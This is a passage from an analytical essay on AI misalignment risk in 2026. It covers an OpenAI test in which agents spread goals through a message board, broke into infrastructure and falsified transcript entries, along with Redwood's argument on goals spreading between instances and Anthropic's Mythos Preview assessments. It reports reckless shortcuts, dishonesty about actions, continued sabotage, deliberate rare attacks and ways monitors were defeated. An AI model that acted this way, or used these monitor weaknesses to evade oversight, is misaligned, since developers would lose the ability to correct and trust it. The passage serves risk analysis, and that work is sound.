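The transcripts are almost entirely from agents that used the board, because OpenAI selected most transcripts by searching for the board's address. The sample is good for studying those agents, since Wijk and colleagues could identify the likely author of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages. But without a comparison group, the transcripts can't show how often agents that never saw the board tried something similar. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.

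The three investigators had six days on site and many transcripts that ran to millions of tokens, so they relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. These reviewing agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out. If it tends to miss the same things as the agents it was reviewing, the counts of ethical doubts and deception may be wrong, and adding more AI reviewers of the same kind wouldn't correct those errors.

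Many transcripts have small gaps, and at least 96 contain entries that agents falsified. Those the investigators found were all small, obvious tests. OpenAI set the dates and agreed on the questions to investigate, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. It could also remove confidential information from the report. METR and Redwood took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

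### Misalignment that starts rarely and spreads

Redwood Research's essay *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, which discusses models from earlier in 2026, argues that a model can pass its tests honestly and still develop dangerous goals while in service. It criticises most developers' risk reports for leaving this out. In rare cases, an instance that normally behaves well might adopt a harmful goal in unusual circumstances, such as when it receives a very ambitious real-world task. Tests before release could easily miss this because they contain few such circumstances.

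The goal could then spread to other instances through shared context. One instance might express it in a shared codebase or on a web page that others read, whether or not it meant to influence them. An instance could also deliberately interfere with the instructions or software that others depend on. According to the essay, ambitious long-term goals are especially likely to spread, because an instance can advance such a goal by getting others to work on it too.

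Current models don't learn from use, but changing an instance's input can still change its behaviour. The essay suggests that spreading divergence through inputs may require less capability than deceiving testers throughout training. A model that deceives its testers has to hide a goal it already holds, whereas divergence that spreads through inputs would leave testers nothing to find before release.

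As a precedent, the essay cites a period when xAI's Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. It treats this as a stray trait that spread between instances through the internet, but gives no details of how this happened. A change to instructions shared by every instance could produce the same pattern. The episode shows that many instances of a deployed model can take on a strange character at once, but the essay doesn't establish that it spread between them.

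Redwood Research still considered it quite unlikely that current models would become consistently hostile in this way. It judged them too unreliable and too poor at long-term planning and stealth, so people would probably notice an attempt quickly. But it expected these limitations to lessen soon. It also warned against being reassured by earlier deployments without such problems, because newer models would be more capable. Failed attempts might also be too rare to serve as a warning, since an instance with no good opportunity might not try.

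### What the incident changed

The incident supports this argument's claim about spread. One agent's request for help led to a channel through which hundreds of agents took up new goals, and some set aside their own tasks to work on what they called the "swarm" or "collective". Testing the agents one at a time would not have shown this. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start such a channel. A test of 100 isolated agents would include no such agent 99% of the time, but a run of 30,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Even if the test included such an agent, it would show only an unanswered request for help.

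The incident is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. It took place during testing, with reduced safeguards, and the agents were mostly trying to pass a test. They rarely wrote about deceiving people, and the investigators reported no lasting plan to gain power. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Customers' instances may therefore be much less likely to start such an attack, but the reduction could matter less if OpenAI ran a hundred times as many of them.

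There now seems to be less reason to expect people to notice quickly. The agents weren't especially stealthy. An internal team at OpenAI saw activity on a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert traced it to agents using a board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' traffic caused an outage on 4 July, and the leaders handling it didn't realise how significant the messages were. A group of agents can therefore go unchecked because the people watching don't recognise what they are seeing.

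OpenAI says its monitoring of agents' reasoning, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It reached that conclusion in hindsight, after studying this kind of behaviour. By 26 August it required such monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

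OpenAI was also building training tasks that reward agents for stopping when a task is impossible and for distrusting unauthorised instructions from other agents. The company would need to test agents in groups to find out whether this training works, because an agent may refuse a bad instruction from one unfamiliar agent but still follow it when hundreds of copies of itself already have.

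## How developers weigh good averages against rare severe failures

In April 2026 Anthropic described its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as the best-aligned it had released and probably the one that posed the greatest alignment risk. It rated that risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low". Its published reasoning for these ratings shows how one developer weighs good typical behaviour against rare severe failures.

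### Fewer failures and more risk

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) compares Mythos Preview to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger overall by leading harder climbs in more dangerous places. Anthropic likewise gave Mythos Preview more access than earlier models and checked on it less often, because it was more capable and reliable.

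The comparison has a simple form:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{tasks} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{average harm per failure}$$

Suppose a new model fails a tenth as often per task as the old one. If people give it three times as many tasks, and each failure does four times as much damage because the model has access to more systems, expected harm is 1.2 times what it was (0.1 × 3 × 4). A developer who compared only the failure rates would report a tenfold improvement.

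The failures that worried Anthropic were mostly reckless shortcuts. When Mythos Preview met a technical obstacle, it sometimes ignored instructions or common sense to finish its task. All the severe cases Anthropic saw involved earlier versions of the model, which had not yet had some of the most effective training. Monitoring also detected dishonesty about such actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two per million completions (0.0002%). A completion is a single response, and a long agent task can take a thousand of them. If these cases were spread evenly across completions, up to one in 500 tasks of that length would contain one. The figure excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

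An average also hides the effect of an instance's history. An outside partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview the record of an AI research project that already contained small acts of sabotage. It was more than twice as likely as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, to continue the sabotage. Anthropic points out that this history was artificial. But an instance can inherit a bad history from another agent's files, and the model with the better average may then be the more dangerous one.

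Calling a model "best-aligned" also only compares it with earlier models. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes extremely misleading outputs as quite common on very hard tasks, though its author had not seen the models tell direct and obviously intentional lies. It draws mostly on experience with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If developers give a better model harder tasks, its failure rate in use may fall much less than its failure rate on a fixed test.

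Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview warns that the company's current methods could easily be inadequate to prevent catastrophic misaligned actions in much more advanced systems. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking skills, and the model's alignment rating alone would not have prevented a general release.

### Widespread and narrow misalignment

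Anthropic's risk estimate has two parts: the chance that the model attempts something seriously harmful, and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. For the first part, Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which the model acts like a single agent with bad goals in most situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which only certain inputs bring out. It suggests roughly measuring coherence by the fraction of possible inputs that trigger misaligned processing inside the model.

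Model B from the earlier example would have a coherence of about 1%. Model A is harder to score because the measure doesn't specify how to count a prompt that triggers bad behaviour only occasionally.

Anthropic considers coherent misalignment more dangerous than rare, independent failures, partly because a model that has bad goals in most situations is more likely to have them when it gets a good opportunity for harm. Its instances could also take many small harmful steps that add up, or make it easier for one another to cause harm. If bad behaviour is rare and failures are independent, other instances can help catch it.

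Coherent misalignment is also easier to find, because more test inputs will trigger it. A narrowly misaligned model may pass even a demanding audit without hiding anything, because it behaves well on nearly everything the auditors try. Anthropic therefore relies more on audits to rule out coherent bad goals, and more on monitored use by its own staff to find narrow ones. It found no sign of coherent bad goals and concluded, with moderate confidence, that Mythos Preview would not attempt the kinds of serious harm the company had considered. On this view, an occasional reckless act is a defect in how the model pursues its task and doesn't imply a significantly higher risk of disaster.

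This reasoning is strongest for harms that require many instances to misbehave in the same way. The six routes to serious harm in Anthropic's assessment differ in how many failures they require. Three of them show the range, and for each, Anthropic graded the factors that reduce the risk.

| Route to harm | Failures required | Factors reducing the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doing deliberately poor work on AI safety research | Very frequent ones | 2 moderate, 2 weak |
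| Poisoning the training data of later models | More than one transcript can usually hold | 1 moderate, 2 weak |
| Starting an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company | One success could be serious | 1 moderate, 3 weak |

Average behaviour is good evidence about the first route, because staff who work with the model every day would probably notice if its research were often bad. The second route depends on consistency across instances, because a single divergent instance would normally produce too little data to change a later model. The third depends on rare behaviour. The model seems to have no inclination to start a copy of itself, but Anthropic considers this only weak protection, because an instance with no larger plan could still start a copy to get around a limit on some ordinary task.

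### The chance that an attack happens only once

A misaligned model could try to avoid detection by acting very rarely. Instances that can't communicate would each have to act at random, with a very low probability. Anthropic tested this by asking models to take a harmless action at a specified low rate. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could do so when the prompt supplied an obvious source of randomness, such as a random string, and a method for using it. Mythos Preview did worse, and in more realistic settings without such help, every model's rate fell to zero.

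The result makes a deliberate strategy of rare attacks less likely, though Anthropic can't rule out that the model underperformed on purpose. But a failure can also be rare because the model samples an unlikely token or receives an unusual prompt, and neither requires the model to be good at randomising.

Anthropic also argues that a model that attacked at all would probably do so more than once, which would give monitors several chances to catch it. Suppose the model has n good opportunities and attacks on each one independently with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is

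$$P(Y=1) = np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

The chance that the model attacks exactly once is highest when p = 1/n, where it is about 37% for large n. Even at that rate, the model will attack either never or at least twice about 63% of the time.

However, more than half of that 63% is cases with no attack. Among the cases with at least one attack, 58% have only one. That share rises to 95% if the expected number of attacks is 0.1 and falls to about 3% if it is 5. The calculation therefore supports Anthropic's argument if the model attacks fairly often, but not if its attacks are rare.

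Even repeated attacks might get through if they used the right method. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring, and the main monitor caught almost none of the attacks that used the best human-devised strategy. Anthropic accepts that it relies partly on the model not knowing the monitors' weaknesses. That is a reasonable defence against isolated instances, but it would weaken if one instance found a working method and shared it, as agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

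### What the audit missed

Anthropic tested its audits by training models to misbehave and checking whether its methods could find the problem. In the most recent of four exercises, a model put bugs into code only after it had worked through several contexts with the same external memory file. The audit didn't detect this behaviour, but the company's monitoring recognised it as harmful when it occurred.

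This model's per-prompt failure rate could be zero in a fresh context, so an auditor could take a million fresh samples and learn nothing about how it behaves with a used memory file. Anthropic notes that nobody in the company was using models in the way that triggered the behaviour, and that a real model with the same flaw would do no harm until someone used it that way. The company is therefore exposed to such a flaw whenever it introduces a new tool. A developer could reduce the risk by repeating the audit after each such change, on both new and long-running instances.

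Monitoring can also miss harm that its designers weren't looking for. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from Anthropic's computing clusters. The first stage of the monitoring flagged both incidents, but a second stage filtered them out before anyone saw them, probably because it prioritized the routes to catastrophe, though someone whose work was deleted might have set different priorities.

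### Motives that change after testing

In its April assessment, Anthropic considered whether a harmful goal could spread from one instance to others. It argued that instances would have to communicate in text, through channels that staff or automated monitors watched, so somebody would probably notice if a goal or complicated plan reached hundreds of instances over several days. It also thought a first attempt would probably fail or produce misbehaviour that was easy to spot. Contact over the open internet would be harder to watch, but Anthropic judged that risk low because few people outside the company had access to the model.

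Redwood Research broadly agreed with this analysis and considered it better than what other developers had published. It found no discussion of the problem in the safety documents for Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.5 or Meta's Muse Spark. It mainly objected that Anthropic left the problem out of its overall rating, which assumes that the model's motives at the start of deployment will represent its later motives. Redwood Research wanted Anthropic to add spread between instances as a separate route to harm, and to discuss how stable the model's motives would be in use.

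The reassurance also depends on the model being too careless to spread a goal unnoticed, which may not last. The spread among OpenAI's agents three months later doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, which covers deployments with monitoring that OpenAI's tests lacked. But it shows that several days may be too long to wait, and that noticing a strange message doesn't guarantee that someone will stop the agents. Anthropic had limited its claim to attacks that take days or do reversible damage.

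### The higher rating in August

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its next full risk report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because it was less certain of them.

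Three known incidents were enough to change the rating, although they hardly affected the average failure rate. This is a sensible way to treat rare severe failures, because a single break-in may provide considerable evidence about whether the developer understood the model correctly, even if it reveals little about how often break-ins happen.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument claim by claim. The report defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards, and divides it between misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment across many situations, and unknown misalignment in particular contexts. For each kind i,

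$$\text{risk}_i = P(\text{occurs}) \times E[\text{harm} \mid \text{occurs}] \times \text{share not prevented}$$

This formula applies the averaging view to catastrophes. It doesn't favour common problems over severe ones, because a rare failure counts in full if the estimate of its harm is right. But the estimates are difficult, and if each of the three factors could be three times too low, the product could be 27 times too low. Anthropic was less confident about the third kind of misalignment than the second, which is consistent with narrow failures generally being hard to find.

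thezvi objects that a narrow trigger isn't necessarily reassuring. The context that brings out bad behaviour might be one in which the model is confident that nobody is testing it, or has a lot to gain. A trigger like that would be rare in tests and common in exactly the situations where harm is greatest. Anthropic's April assessment accepts that a rare trigger could coincide with a good opportunity but expects this seldom to happen. It would be a poor assumption for a model that recognised its opportunities.

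He also doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, since it found the break-ins only when OpenAI's troubles led it to search old transcripts. And he questions the list of routes to harm, which had grown to eight, because having answers to the dangers the company foresaw is weak evidence about any it didn't foresee.

Several of the report's claims depend on the claim that the models are not good at acting covertly. Anthropic acknowledges that if this is wrong, many of the others fail too. Arguments that share an assumption can fail together, for the same reason that copies of a model can. Suppose three arguments for safety each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all fail when it is, the chance is at least 5%.

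This kind of structure resembles a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers of other safety-critical systems have long used safety cases. For a model with many instances, an argument that holds in the context of a hundred isolated agents may not hold for 30,000 that share files, so a safety case would have to cover how many instances will run and what they can pass to one another.

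### OpenAI's pause

In response to its own incident, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in August while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company also tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems.

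The average result would have given OpenAI little reason to pause training, because only a small share of the agents in the test had joined the attack. OpenAI acted on the severity of what those agents did, and a pause makes sense if the tendency lies in the weights that all the instances share. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, although it had decided not to release an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos. The two companies didn't necessarily weigh rare failures differently, because only OpenAI's incident had spread between instances.

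### Developers as their own assessors

In each of these cases, the company that built the model chose which harms to count and how to describe the risk. Anthropic's misalignment ratings leave out honest mistakes, for example, so they don't measure all the damage a model's errors might do. The ratings are also given in words, with no published number for "very low", so outsiders can't check whether a given failure rate is consistent with that rating or how much "low" differs from it.

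Anthropic also had Claude models do part of the assessment by grading tests, monitoring training and watching for misbehaviour in use. To check for collusion, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, some picked at random or by text search. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering with scores. This is useful evidence against widespread bias in the graders, but tens of hours of reading would be unlikely to catch a grader that failed once in a million transcripts.

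Outside reviewers can disagree with a developer's reading of the same material. In another part of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR, which had access to some unpublished information, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report didn't adequately support that rating. It had significant concerns about the rigour of the overall argument and how Anthropic had interpreted its test results.
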